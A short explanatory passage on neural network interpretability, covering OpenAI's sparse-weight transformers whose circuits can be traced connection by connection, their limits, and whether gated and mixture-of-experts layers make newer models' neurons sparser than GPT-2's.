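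Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, they could remove most of the network and follow the remaining circuit one connection at a time, which is impossible with the 100,000 connections in the agreement circuit. Such models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

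Ordinary models may be becoming somewhat sparser. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers and mixture-of-experts designs both favour using few neurons at once. If this is right, neurons in newer models should be easier to work with than those in GPT-2, from which researchers formed much of their view of MLP layers.
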